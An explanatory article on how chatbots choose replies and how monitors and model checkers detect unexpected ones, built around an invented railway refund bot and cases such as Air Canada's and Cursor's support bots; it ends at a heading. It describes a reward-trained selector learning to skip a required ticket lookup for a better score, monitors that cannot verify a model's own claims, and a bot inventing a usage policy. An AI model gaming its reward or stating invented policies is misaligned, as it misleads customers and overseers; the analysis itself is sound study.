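# Detecting unexpected chatbot responses: rule-based dialogue policies and learned neural models

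## How does a chatbot choose its reply, and when is a reply unexpected?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation with a person, in typed text or speech. Some chatbots are made just for chatting, while others, which researchers call task-oriented, help a person do something, such as book a seat or claim money back. The first famous chatbot, ELIZA (1966), matched keywords in the user's sentence against patterns its programmer had written and turned the sentence into a reply, so "You hate me" became "What makes you think I hate you". In 1977, a travel-planning system called GUS introduced the frame, which works like a form whose blanks (origin, destination, date) the program fills by asking questions. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, credit GUS with setting the industrial pattern for more than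 thirty years. Chatbots then came to rely more and more on neural networks trained on example conversations. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many people have known chatbots mainly as large language models, networks that are trained on vast amounts of text and compose their own sentences.

These designs differ in how much anyone can know beforehand about what the program will say. If a designer wrote every reply, they can at least list them. There is no such list for a network trained to write its own replies, so its designer needs another way to detect bad ones, preferably without having to list every good one.

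An invented chatbot that handles railway refunds will serve as an example. Its designer defined five categories of user message, called intents: ask for a refund, give a ticket number, confirm, decline, and other. The bot is always in one of six states: nothing known yet, waiting for a ticket number, waiting for a yes or no, ticket too old, claim filed, or handed over to staff. The railway allows refunds only within 30 days of travel, and the bot must look up the ticket before it promises a refund. The designer also wrote and approved ten replies.

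| Approved reply | When the designer meant the bot to send it |
|---|---|
| "Hello. Do you want to claim a refund?" | The conversation opens |
| "What is your ticket number?" | The customer asks for a refund |
| "I can't find that ticket. Please check the number." | The lookup finds nothing |
| "Your ticket for [journey] qualifies for a refund. Shall I file the claim?" | The lookup finds a journey in the last 30 days |
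| "This ticket is too old. You can claim within 30 days of travel." | The lookup finds an older journey |
| "I have filed your claim." | The customer confirms |
| "All right, I won't file a claim." | The customer declines |
| "I'm passing you to a member of staff." | The customer asks again after a refusal |
| "Sorry, I didn't understand. Could you rephrase that?" | The message fits no other intent |
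| "Thank you. Goodbye." | The customer writes again after the bot files the claim |

One day a customer asks how long she has to claim, and the bot answers: "You can claim within 90 days."

### From message to reply

Suppose the bot has asked for a ticket number, and a customer types "it's RX4821, the 9.40 to York on 3 May". The language-understanding component assigns the message to an intent, here "give a ticket number", and extracts the details. A common technique labels each word as the beginning of a detail, the continuation of one, or neither, so that "3" begins a date and "May" continues it. Another step converts the details into a standard form that a database can use.

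The bot then updates its dialogue state, the record of the conversation so far, adding new details to those from earlier messages. In an example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, a user asks for a cheap restaurant, then for Thai food downtown, and then asks "Where is it?" After the third message, the state still includes the price, cuisine and area.

The ticket lookup comes next. *ESAinsTOD* (2026), a paper on training models for this kind of dialogue, places the database query between the state update and the decision, and describes each step as depending on the output of the one before. An early mistake can therefore affect every later step. If the first component reads RX4821 as RX4827, the customer will be told about someone else's journey even if every later step works correctly.

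The dialogue policy uses the state and the lookup result to choose what the bot does or says next. Here it picks the action "offer a refund". A last component then puts the action into words, which the refund bot does by filling the blank in an approved sentence. The same action can be worded in different ways, so someone who knows what a bot will do may still not know what it will say. Jurafsky and Martin, for example, show two sentences with the same content that both recommend a French restaurant called Au Midi.

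### Three kinds of dialogue policy

In a rule-based policy, every decision follows from rules or a flowchart that a designer wrote. Early commercial policies were very simple. The chatbot asked questions until the form was full, queried the database, and reported the result. The original refund bot works this way. If its state is "waiting for a ticket number" and the lookup finds a journey eleven days ago, a rule determines the reply.

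A learned selector is a trained model that picks the next action from a fixed list written by a designer. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems*, an earlier chapter of the same textbook, express the choice as a formula, which in simplified notation reads

Â = argmax P(A | filled slots, last action, last message), taken over every action A on the list.

The model estimates a probability for each action from the details collected so far and the latest exchange, and the bot carries out the most probable action. For example, if the refund bot's selector gives "offer a refund" 0.81, "ask for the ticket number" 0.12 and all other actions a combined 0.07, the bot offers a refund. Rasa, a widely used chatbot toolkit, works similarly. *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) explains that each Rasa policy can score every possible action, and the toolkit follows the best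 score from the highest-ranked policy. Designers can also train a selector by reward. Jurafsky and Martin describe a film-recommendation system with only three actions (answer, confirm, ask for more). Its training gave a large reward for ending with the right details, a large penalty for ending with wrong ones, and a small penalty for each question to keep it from asking endlessly. A selector restricted to the ten approved replies can't produce "90 days", but it can produce "I have filed your claim" when no claim exists.

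A generative model composes its reply piece by piece instead of choosing from a fixed list. It may also take over the rest of the pipeline. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes systems in which a single network handles understanding, state tracking, decision and wording. Of the three refund bots, only the generative one could write the sentence about 90 days without a template. It is also the only one that could have answered the customer's question properly, because the best reply on the approved list is "Sorry, I didn't understand."

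Real products mix these kinds, and a chatbot labelled "rule-based" often includes a trained model. A designer can recognise intents with handwritten patterns, for instance by treating any message that contains "wake me" or "set an alarm" as an alarm request, but most systems use a trained classifier instead, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 chapter. Gatti and colleagues describe the usual arrangement: machine learning identifies the intent, hard-coded logic typically determines the action, and the developer has written the answers. Jurafsky and Martin add that handwritten rules can remain more precise than a trained classifier in some cases, such as negation. A classifier may well label "I don't want my money back, I want the next train" as a refund request. The bot would then follow its rules correctly and ask for the customer's ticket number, even though she doesn't want a refund.

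### Three meanings of "unexpected"

The reply "You can claim within 90 days" doesn't help distinguish between definitions of "unexpected", because it fits all of them. It is not one of the ten approved replies, it contradicts the 30-day rule, and if years of transcripts mention only 30 days, it differs from those too.

An unspecified reply is one that no designer wrote or approved for that situation, whether or not it is good. A rule-breaking reply contradicts a stated requirement. An unusual reply is rare or out of place compared with past conversations. Other replies from the refund bot's various versions show how these three kinds differ from one another and from false replies.

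| Reply and circumstances | Unspecified | Rule-breaking | Unusual | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You can claim within 90 days." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The ticket number is the code under the barcode." A generative version sends this many times a day, correctly. | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Your ticket qualifies for a refund." The designer's flowchart skips the lookup by mistake, so every customer gets this. | No | Yes | No | Depends on the ticket |
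| "I'm passing you to a member of staff." Correct, and sent in one conversation in a thousand. | No | No | Yes | No |
| "I have filed your claim." The claims system accepted the request and then lost it. | No | No | No | Yes |

People buy generative models to get replies like the barcode one, and a check that flagged everything outside the approved list would block it. The skipped lookup is harder to detect. The designer approved the reply for that point in the flowchart, and it appears often in the transcripts, so neither the approved list nor a comparison with past conversations would flag it. Only a check against the written requirement would reveal the fault. Some of those customers do hold valid tickets, so the reply is true for them, but it still breaks the rule because the bot skipped the lookup.

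Checking replies against rules can also miss unexpected ones. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a software failure as a deviation of the observed behaviour from the required behaviour, which corresponds to the rule-breaking sense. The refund bot has two requirements, and a reply about last night's football violates neither. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses a wider definition, in which a service can fail because it does not comply with its specification, the written statement of what it must do, or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. If the railway extends its limit and nobody edits the specification, a bot that keeps quoting 30 days fails in the second way, though it still passes every check against the specification.

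### What a monitor is

A monitor is a program, separate from the dialogue policy, that observes the conversation and flags replies or actions. Leucker and Schallhart define it more abstractly as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The trace is the ordered record of events. For the York customer, it would contain five events: message received, intent "give a ticket number", database call for RX4821, journey found, and action "offer a refund". The verdict may be a probability. A yes-or-no monitor needs at least one more value, "inconclusive". For example, if a rule requires a lookup before a promise, the verdict is inconclusive while the trace contains neither. Once the trace contains a promise with no lookup before it, the verdict is a violation, whatever comes later.

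A monitor's input limits what it can detect. That input may include message text, intents, chosen actions and database calls, but few monitors receive all of them. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, states the limit formally. Let obs(τ) be the part of a trace τ that the monitor receives, and b(τ) the correct answer to the question it checks. An exact monitor is possible only if obs(τ) = obs(τ′) always implies b(τ) = b(τ′). Two conversations that look identical to the monitor must therefore have the same correct answer. A monitor that reads only the refund bot's messages cannot check the lookup rule exactly, because the bot can send "Your ticket qualifies" with or without a database call. The problem remains if a generative bot adds "I have checked your ticket", since it can write that without checking. Ferrando likewise argues that a model's statement that someone approved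 an action is not evidence that anyone did.

Generative models also make observation harder. The monitor in *RV4Chatbot* works on intents and actions, and Gatti and colleagues leave generative chatbots for future work, noting that intents may be unavailable there. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, calls a language model's full reasoning state inaccessible, which leaves the monitor with outputs and a few signals such as probabilities. One workaround is TemporalGuard, a tool described in *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods. It converts the messages of a conversation into simple true-or-false statements and checks rules over the resulting sequence. For the refund bot, one such statement might be "the bot has promised a refund". The translation can be inaccurate, so the monitor may apply a sound rule to an event that never happened.

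Whether a monitor can prevent a wrong reply depends on when it checks the bot. In the general *RV4Chatbot* design, the bot submits the recognised intent to the monitor, and later submits its chosen action before carrying it out. If the monitor reports a violation at either point, the bot drops the action, explains the problem to the user and waits for new input. These checks added little delay in the one trial that Gatti and colleagues timed, a twelve-message conversation about placing objects on a simulated factory floor, but they didn't test a busy service with long rule lists. In their version for Rasa, the monitor can halt the bot only just after a wrong action, because of the way Rasa chains its decisions. They accepted this limitation because the addition took only about 150 lines of code and three lines of configuration. A monitor can also check recorded conversations offline, which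 helps to find faults but is too late to stop the replies.

Whether late detection is good enough depends on what the reply leads to. On a simulated factory floor, someone can remove a robot from the wrong square. But a customer who has read "90 days" may put her ticket away and come back in week ten, and a correction helps her only if it reaches her before then.

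## How far can a rule-based policy's replies be known in advance?

The flowchart version of the refund bot can send only the ten replies its designer approved. Its policy is a mathematical function, a = π(s, i), so the same inputs always give the same output. Here s is the dialogue state, i is the intent of the customer's latest message, and a is the action, which is either sending an approved reply or first looking up a ticket. With six states and five intents, the whole policy fits in a table of 30 cells. These are 20 of those cells.

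| State | Ask for a refund | Give a ticket number | Confirm | Decline | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | "What is your ticket number?" | Look up the ticket | "What is your ticket number?" | "All right, I won't file a claim." | "Sorry, I didn't understand." |
| Waiting for a ticket number | "What is your ticket number?" | Look up the ticket | "What is your ticket number?" | "All right, I won't file a claim." | "Sorry, I didn't understand." |
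| Waiting for a yes or no | "Your ticket qualifies. Shall I file the claim?" | Look up the ticket | "I have filed your claim." | "All right, I won't file a claim." | "Sorry, I didn't understand." |
| Ticket too old | "I'm passing you to a member of staff." | Look up the ticket | "Sorry, I didn't understand." | "All right, I won't file a claim." | "Sorry, I didn't understand." |

The same message can get different replies depending on the state. When a customer types "yes" to the bot's opening question, the bot asks for her ticket number, but when she types "yes" after the offer, it replies, "I have filed your claim."

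The cells marked "Look up the ticket" are unfinished because the reply depends on whether the ticket is in the database and whether the journey was in the last 30 days. Adding these two yes-or-no facts to the function's inputs multiplies the table by four, to 120 cells. A ticket that isn't in the database has no journey date, so 30 of the 120 combinations can't occur. The lookup also matters only when the customer has just given a ticket number. The designer therefore has 42 decisions to make, 24 for the other four intents and 18 for ticket numbers (six states, each with three possible lookup results).

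A manager at the railway could read 42 decisions and ten replies before launch and approve or reject each one. One reply contains a blank for the journey, so the bot can produce one version of it for each journey in the database. The manager can approve the words around the blank but has to rely on the database for the journey details.

The whole table becomes hard to read as a bot grows, even though the replies stay easy to read. Each extra yes-or-no fact, such as whether the customer holds a railcard, can double the number of cells. Ten such facts could turn 120 cells into 122,880, while the bot might still need only a few dozen replies.

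### A specification for every situation

Builders of commercial telephone systems made it a principle to specify the system's behaviour completely and explicitly for every situation that could arise. Pieraccini and Huerta (2005), in *Where do we go from here?*, call this VUI-completeness, after the voice user interface, the part of a phone system that callers hear and speak to. Whatever a caller says, the only acceptable outcomes are that the caller completes the task as the design document describes or that the system switches to a fallback, such as passing the call to an operator.

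The design document was usually a graph of all the dialogue states, with tables detailing each one. It included the exact wording of every prompt and the kinds of answer the system would accept at that point. The paying client approved the document, and a team of developers then built the system it described.

A client had good reason to want this, because a company is responsible for what its phone line tells callers and can't approve behaviour that nobody has listed. The document also made the finished product easier to judge. Pieraccini and Huerta cite a set of American evaluations in which several research groups built travel-planning systems to common requirements. They argue that if the groups had shared a complete specification, part of the evaluation would have been checking each system against it. Commercial projects did check their systems against a specification, at least in theory.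 Speech Technology's *VUI Review Testing* (2006) describes three stages: testers walk through the dialogue's paths, a designer plays the caller in set scenarios, and the client runs its own acceptance tests. According to the article, companies far too often shorten or skip the designer's stage.

Complete specifications were practical partly because the systems limited what callers could say. A prompt such as "Are you interested in arrivals or departures?" suggests its own answers, and the speech recogniser could then be set to recognise little else. Specifying every case takes more work when callers volunteer information. If a system asks for a flight date, a caller may answer with any combination of date, origin, destination and airline, which makes 15 combinations at a single point in the flowchart. Pieraccini and Huerta consider it impractical to draw them all. They describe a solution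 that stores the details in a shared memory and tests a few conditions in a fixed order, asking for the origin if it is missing, then the destination if that is missing, and so on. Four such rules handle all 15 combinations. However, a position in the flowchart no longer identifies the whole state of the conversation, so predicting the next prompt also requires knowing what is in the memory.

A fallback makes a specification easy to complete, because one "otherwise" rule fills every empty cell, but the resulting reply can be silly. In the refund bot's table, the fallback covers a customer who types "OK" after learning that her ticket is too old. None of the other nine replies fits, so the bot asks her to rephrase "OK".

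Fallbacks also tend to go untested. *Assessing Task-based Chatbots* (2026) describes a trial of automatically generated tests on chatbots built with Google's Dialogflow toolkit. The tests missed the fallback intents in every chatbot, and in 30% of the chatbots they missed intents that become available only after an earlier exchange. *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025), which planted faults in chatbots to see whether the testing tool Botium would detect them, offers an explanation. A fallback intent handles messages that match no known intent with enough confidence, and designers' example phrases rarely cover such messages. Botium's test conversations were also very short, with no follow-up questions. A company may therefore have tested its fallbacks, the half of VUI-completeness meant to catch surprises, less than the other half.

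### Checking the flowchart before launch

Someone who reads a table cell by cell can miss a fault that appears only after several steps. A model checker is a program that looks for such faults by examining every state a design can reach. It starts at the opening state, follows each transition, records every new state, and stops when no transition leads to a new one.

This takes far less work than testing every conversation. The refund bot distinguishes seven kinds of customer message: four intents that need no lookup, and a ticket number with three possible results. Six messages can therefore form 7⁶, or 117,649, different conversations. But every conversation moves among the same six states, so the checker has only 42 arrows to follow, one for each of the designer's decisions.

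Silva, Rodrigues and Canedo (2023), in *A Modeling Strategy for the Verification of Context-Oriented Chatbot Conversational Flows*, applied this method to chatbots with UPPAAL, an established model checker. They argue that testing can't cover every branch of a context-aware chatbot, and that a model checker can find gaps and inconsistencies before anyone writes the code. Their method provides templates for translating the parts of a chatbot into UPPAAL's elements. Gatti and colleagues report that the trial involved a hotel-booking chatbot. A few developers with different levels of experience said the method helped them refine requirements and prototype conversations. Their feedback is evidence that developers can use the method, but it doesn't measure how many faults the method catches.

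A designer writes the properties that UPPAAL should check as short formulas. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026), which deals with simulation models rather than chatbots, uses two of the most common. The formula A[] not deadlock means that the system can always continue, whichever path it takes. E<> system.phase means that at least one path reaches the named phase. For the refund bot, E<> bot.ClaimFiled would fail if the designer had forgotten the arrow that leads to a filed claim.

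Designers can also test their own requirements. The formula A[] (bot.Offered imply looked_up) means that the bot never offers a refund without having looked up the ticket. A flowchart that skips the lookup by mistake fails this test before any customer uses the bot. Designers have to test for other faults separately. For example, a customer who keeps mistyping her number could get the reply "I can't find that ticket" forever. A deadlock check misses this loop because the bot always has a next step.

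The checker examines a model of the conversation, though, which leaves out some parts of the chatbot. An arrow labelled "confirm" stands for every message that the classifier will label "confirm", and the checker treats that label as correct. *An ontology-based chatbot for crises management* (2020) used UPPAAL for the state machine that drove the conversation in a chatbot giving information on the coronavirus. It validated the store of facts behind the answers separately, by whether the chatbot could support its intended uses. Gatti and colleagues likewise suggest combining UPPAAL with checks made while the bot runs, when the actual labels are available.

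### How a correct flowchart can still give a wrong reply

Misread messages are one cause. Suppose the refund bot's classifier assigns the right intent to 95% of messages. If errors are independent, it classifies all six messages in a six-turn conversation correctly with probability 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, so about 26% of such conversations contain at least one error. To bring that down to 5%, the classifier would need to be right on about 99.1% of messages.

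Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a customer with an unusual way of writing may confuse the classifier repeatedly. If the errors all fell in the same few conversations, 5% of conversations would contain errors, and every message in those would be misread. If no conversation had more than one error, 30% would contain one. A designer can't tell from the average accuracy alone how the errors are spread across conversations.

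The damage from a misclassified message also depends on the state. While the bot is waiting for a ticket number, confusing "ask for a refund" with "confirm" changes nothing, because the bot gives the same reply to both. While it is waiting for a yes or no, a customer who answers "no problem" may get "All right, I won't file a claim". If the bot instead mistakes a no for a yes, it files a claim the customer didn't want. Pieraccini and Huerta describe how commercial phone systems dealt with this by using a strict prompt at confirmations ("Please say yes or no") and accepting only those words, some synonyms and a few commands such as "help".

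Rules that are each sensible can also produce wrong replies when combined. A designer might write separate rules instead of a table, including "if the customer confirms, file the claim". This works after a refund offer. But when the customer with the old ticket types "OK", the classifier labels that as a confirmation too, and the bot tells her "I have filed your claim." The rule lacks a condition that the designer would have had to consider when filling in the table. The order of the rules also matters. If the bot uses the first rule that fits, a rule about old tickets would prevent the mistaken claim if it came before this one, but would never take effect if it came after. Forty rules make 780 pairs, and adding one more rule gives the designer forty new pairs to check. In the experiments with planted faults, removing steps from chatbots built with Rasa sometimes left rules and example conversations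 that contradicted each other.

Wrong data can also produce a wrong reply. If the railway's database lists a customer's York journey of 3 May under 3 March, the bot tells her that her ticket is too old, even though the classifier identified her request correctly, the rules worked, and a manager approved the sentence. Checking the flowchart could not reveal the mistake, because its rules assume the date is correct.

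### Woolworths' Olive

Old replies can also cause surprises, even when the bot sends them exactly as written. In February 2026, customers who phoned the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths complained that its assistant, Olive, had started to talk about its family. One caller gave a date of birth and was told that Olive's mother was born in the same year, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026). Another caller, quoted in Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* (2026), said Olive talked about an uncle who was "one of the 1st ever fuel cells" and then asked for a postcode.

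Woolworths said that a member of its team had written several replies about birthdays for its chatbot, Olive, years earlier to make it more personal. The company removed them after complaints. The replies had looked like a language model malfunctioning, and *Woolworths “Angry Mother” AI Chatbot Sparks Concerns Over Misleading Responses* (Roche, 2026) reported the story as a concern about the safety of generative AI. Woolworths had announced in January that it would work with Google to make Olive more capable, but the new version had not yet launched.

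This account comes only from the company, but it fits most of what callers reported. The odd remarks came after the question about a date of birth, and the joke about the uncle leads into the next question on a form. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026), which Mint also carried, suggests that anything resembling a birthdate triggered a matching "fun fact" in an old decision tree. Woolworths' statement about birthday replies doesn't explain one second-hand report, in which a user on X wrote that Olive had told a relative it was a real person and had recalled its mother's "angry voice".

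Olive, too, was only partly rule-based. Wilson's *Woolworths AI assistant keeps telling people that it has a mother* reports that the company describes Olive as an "AI-empowered digital assistant" that uses pre-programmed scripts for some responses. The University of Sydney's analysis says that a language model powers Olive, and attributes some wrong prices, which its author found in further testing, to a weak connection between the model and current price data. If both accounts are right, a person wrote Olive's strange remarks, while the model produced the wrong prices.

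The line about the mother was not an unspecified reply under the definitions used for the refund bot, since somebody wrote it for callers who gave their date of birth, but it still surprised the callers. It is unclear whether Woolworths' current staff had forgotten the lines or still thought them charming; the company said that many customers had praised Olive's personality. Olive began in 2018 as a website chatbot and later moved to the phone, and a joke that someone approved for one setting may need another review before it is used in a different one. A script makes that review possible because its replies are stored. A search for "mother" would have found the line, and deleting it stopped Olive from saying it.

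### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A well-known wrong answer from a customer-service chatbot also involves a refund and a 90-day limit. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. The reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept such requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of $1,630.36, applied for the reduced fare within a week, and didn't get it.

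In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal in Canada, found that the airline had negligently misrepresented its own procedure and ordered it to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers answered that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot.

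Rivers made no finding about the chatbot's technology, and he didn't need to, since the airline was responsible in either case. He noted that Air Canada "did not provide any information about the nature of its chatbot". Many later accounts still treat the reply as an AI system's invention, which the decision doesn't support. *AI Gone Wild*, an article by the law firm Manatt, says the chatbot "fabricated" the refund policy. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) discusses the case under a heading about AI hallucinations, the usual word for false statements that a model makes up.

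Some details suggest that the reply was scripted. The conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT, when few companies used language models to answer customers. The reply named the airline's refund form and included a formatted link, as a prepared answer would. An Air Canada representative later admitted to "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But language models were already on sale in 2022, and one could have produced such a reply from text on the airline's site. Because the evidence doesn't settle whether the reply was scripted or generated, the case is a poor example of generative models' errors.

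Air Canada's chance of catching the error before the conversation depended on how the chatbot's answer was produced. If an employee wrote the answer, or if the policy changed and nobody updated the answer, a colleague could have found the contradiction by comparing the chatbot's replies with the page they linked to. If a model composed the answer, it may not have existed for anyone to check until Moffatt asked the question.

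### What the designer can predict

When the York customer types her ticket number, the refund bot is in the state "waiting for a ticket number". If the software follows the table, she can get one of six replies. The correct one offers her a refund. A faulty lookup could produce "I can't find that ticket" or "This ticket is too old". A misread message could produce "What is your ticket number?", "All right, I won't file a claim" or "Sorry, I didn't understand."

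At this point the designer can rule out the other four approved replies and every sentence that isn't on the list, such as "You can claim within 90 days." But to know which of the six replies this customer will get, the designer would have to know how she will phrase her message, what intent the classifier will assign to it, and what the database will contain that day.

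## Why can a learned model give a reply that nobody specified?

A learned model is trained on a limited number of examples, but it has to respond to every conversation, including ones its designer never considered. In the flowchart version of the refund bot, a person made each of the 42 decisions. If the railway replaces the flowchart with a trained selector, training determines those decisions, and the designer has to run the model to find out what they are. The selector may then send an approved reply in a situation it wasn't approved for, and a generative model can also write new sentences.

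### Training a selector by reward

Some selectors learn by trial and error, trying different actions in many practice conversations, often with a simulated customer. Each conversation ends with a score, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Nobody marks the right action at each step, so the selector learns what the designer wants only through the score.

Suppose the refund bot earns 20 points for filing a claim and loses 1 point for each step it takes. If it asks for the ticket number, looks up the ticket, offers a refund and files the claim, it scores 16. If it skips the lookup, it scores 17, even when the customer's ticket is too old. Training would therefore favour skipping the lookup, even though the railway's rules require it. A penalty of 50 points for any claim without a lookup would fix this, but the designer has to foresee the fault or notice it during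 training.

### How TED chooses an action

Other selectors learn from example conversations that show the right action at each step. *Dialogue Transformers* (Vlasov, Mosig and Nichol, 2019) introduced one called TED (Transformer Embedding Dialogue policy), which became part of the Rasa toolkit. TED represents the conversation and each action on the designer's list as vectors (lists of numbers), and picks the action whose vector best matches the conversation's.

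In its usual form, TED first encodes each turn as zeros and ones. When the York customer sends her ticket number, the encoding has a 1 for "give a ticket number" and a 0 for each of the other four intents. Other digits record the bot's previous action and which details it has stored.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes the sequence of turns. It weights each earlier turn by how much that turn matters for the next action, and recalculates the weights for each new action. In an example that Vlasov and colleagues plot, TED ignored small talk in the middle of a booking and used the earlier turns about the booking.

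The network condenses the result into a vector of 20 numbers, and each possible action has its own vector of 20 numbers. TED compares two vectors by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The table shows a simplified example with two numbers per vector instead of 20 and a conversation vector of (2, 1).

| Action | Action's vector | Similarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
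| Offer a refund | (0.8, 0.4) | 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 0.63 |
| Ask for the ticket number | (0.3, 0.4) | 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Pass to staff | (0.5, −0.5) | 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.14 |

A formula called the softmax produces the last column:

confidence of an action = e^(its similarity) / sum of e^(similarity) over all actions.

The bot offers a refund because that action has the highest similarity.

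Training adjusts the network so that the right action in each example scores higher than a sample of wrong ones. For a single step, the loss that training is meant to reduce is equivalent to −log(confidence of the right action). If offering a refund is right, a confidence of 0.63 gives a loss of about 0.46, and a confidence of 0.9 gives about 0.11. This loss is calculated only for conversations in the training set. The network's behavior in any other conversation is a by-product of the vectors it learned from the training set.

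Some action always gets the highest confidence, however strange the conversation, because the confidences must add up to 1. The confidences also depend only on the differences between the similarities. If the three similarities in the table were −3.0, −4.0 and −4.5, every action would match the conversation badly, but the softmax would still produce confidences of 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14.

Suppose no customer in the training conversations asked about two tickets. A new customer successfully claims for one ticket, gives the number of a second, learns that it is too old, and types "OK". In the training conversations, customers who confirmed after a successful lookup usually received the reply "I have filed your claim". This conversation also contains a successful lookup and a confirmation, so TED may choose the same reply. The manager approved that sentence, but not for a customer whose ticket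 the bot has just refused.

The designer can't find all such cases by reading a table of states, because TED by default uses the whole conversation. A program could run all 117,649 six-message conversations through the selector, but a manager couldn't read all the results, and adding a seventh message to each conversation would multiply the number by seven.

It can also be hard to say which action is right. Vlasov and colleagues tested TED on MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person played a customer and another played a clerk. When TED received the correct intents, it chose the clerk's recorded action 73% of the time. When it worked from the raw text and had to pick one of 56,128 recorded responses, it chose the clerk's response 64% of the time. But many of the mismatches may have been good replies. In one example, the clerk only asked for more details, while TED also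 gave information about a train. Clerks also differed in when they asked customers whether they needed anything else, so there was no single correct action for the model to learn.

### Rules, memory and TED in one chatbot

A Rasa chatbot can run several policies at once. The table shows three common ones.

| Policy | How it chooses an action | Confidence | Default priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule policy | Applies rules that the designer wrote | Can be 1 | 6 |
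| Memoization policy | Finds an example conversation with the same recent turns and repeats its next action | 1 for a match, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| TED | Compares vectors | Between 0 and 1 | 1 |

Each policy proposes an action. According to *Policies*, a page of Rasa's version 3 documentation, the chatbot follows the proposal with the highest confidence and uses priority only to break ties. Gatti and colleagues instead write that the highest-ranked policy decides. Rasa's documentation is the better authority on its own software, and a Rasa code reference explicitly gives the same rule, with exceptions for predictions that don't use the customer's message and for predictions made directly from its text.

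The two accounts usually lead to the same action, because a matching rule can have both the highest confidence and the highest priority. They differ if, for example, a custom policy with priority 5 predicts "pass to staff" with confidence 0.5 while TED predicts "offer a refund" with confidence 0.63. By Rasa's own account, the chatbot offers the refund.

Gatti and colleagues added their monitor to Rasa as another policy and gave it priority 6 so that it would take precedence. But under Rasa's documented rule, a high priority doesn't help a policy that reports a lower confidence than another policy. The rule policy also has priority 6, so if a designer's rule and the monitor both reported a confidence of 1, Rasa would choose between them at random, according to the documentation.

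A memorised match can also be misleading because the memoization policy looks back only a set number of turns, three in Rasa's example. If the refund bot refused a ticket four turns ago and didn't store the refusal, the recent turns might match a training example that ends with "I have filed your claim". The policy would then propose that reply with a confidence of 1.

Rasa also has a fallback for when no policy is confident enough, with a default threshold of 0.3. If TED spread its confidence evenly over the ten replies and the ticket lookup, each would get about 0.09, and the fallback would trigger. It wouldn't trigger in the case with similarities of −3.0, −4.0 and −4.5, because the winning action still has a confidence of 0.63. The threshold detects when confidence is spread across several actions, not when a conversation is unfamiliar. Rasa has a separate experimental detector for customer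 messages that are unlikely in context.

### Writing a reply one token at a time

A generative model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let c stand for everything the model receives, including the designer's instructions, the conversation and any lookup result. The probability of a reply made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is

P(w₁…wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁…wₙ₋₁).

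At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given c and the tokens already written. The bot selects a token, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the refund bot has written "You can claim within", and the model gives "30" a probability of 0.95, "28" 0.02, "90" 0.01 and all other tokens a combined 0.02. Many bots sample, meaning they pick each token at random in proportion to these probabilities. One customer in a hundred would then read "You can claim within 90". The next token would almost certainly be "days", so the sentence would be as fluent as the correct one. Always taking the most probable token would remove this variation between customers, but if that token were wrong, every customer would get the wrong answer.

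A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³⁰, or about 10¹⁴¹, different strings of 30 tokens. Almost all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ were a sensible reply, there would be about 10⁴¹ sensible replies, far too many for anyone to review.

A small risk at each token can add up. Suppose every token had an independent 0.1% chance of starting an error. The probability of an error would then be 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%, in a 30-token reply and about 26% in a 300-token reply. In real replies, the risk varies from token to token. In "You can claim within 90 days", for example, nearly all the risk is in the number.

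In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, trace false replies to what models learn from text and how developers test them. They point out that people also produce one word at a time, so composing a reply token by token doesn't by itself explain why false replies are common.

### Cursor's one-device policy

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps people write software, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One user asked customer support about this and got an email from "Sam". The email said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek, which quotes it from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

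Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that programmers often use several machines, and that some announced they were cancelling their subscriptions. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative corrected the statement on Reddit three hours later. Michael Truell, a company co-founder, apologised and attributed the incident to an AI hallucination and a fault in how Cursor managed logins, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

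In this case, the company itself said that an AI bot had produced the false answer, which makes it better evidence about generative models than Moffatt's conversation with Air Canada's chatbot. The invented policy was also believable, because many subscriptions limit the number of devices and such a limit would have explained the logouts. The bot could have said it didn't know the cause and passed the question to an engineer.

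### Why models answer instead of admitting ignorance

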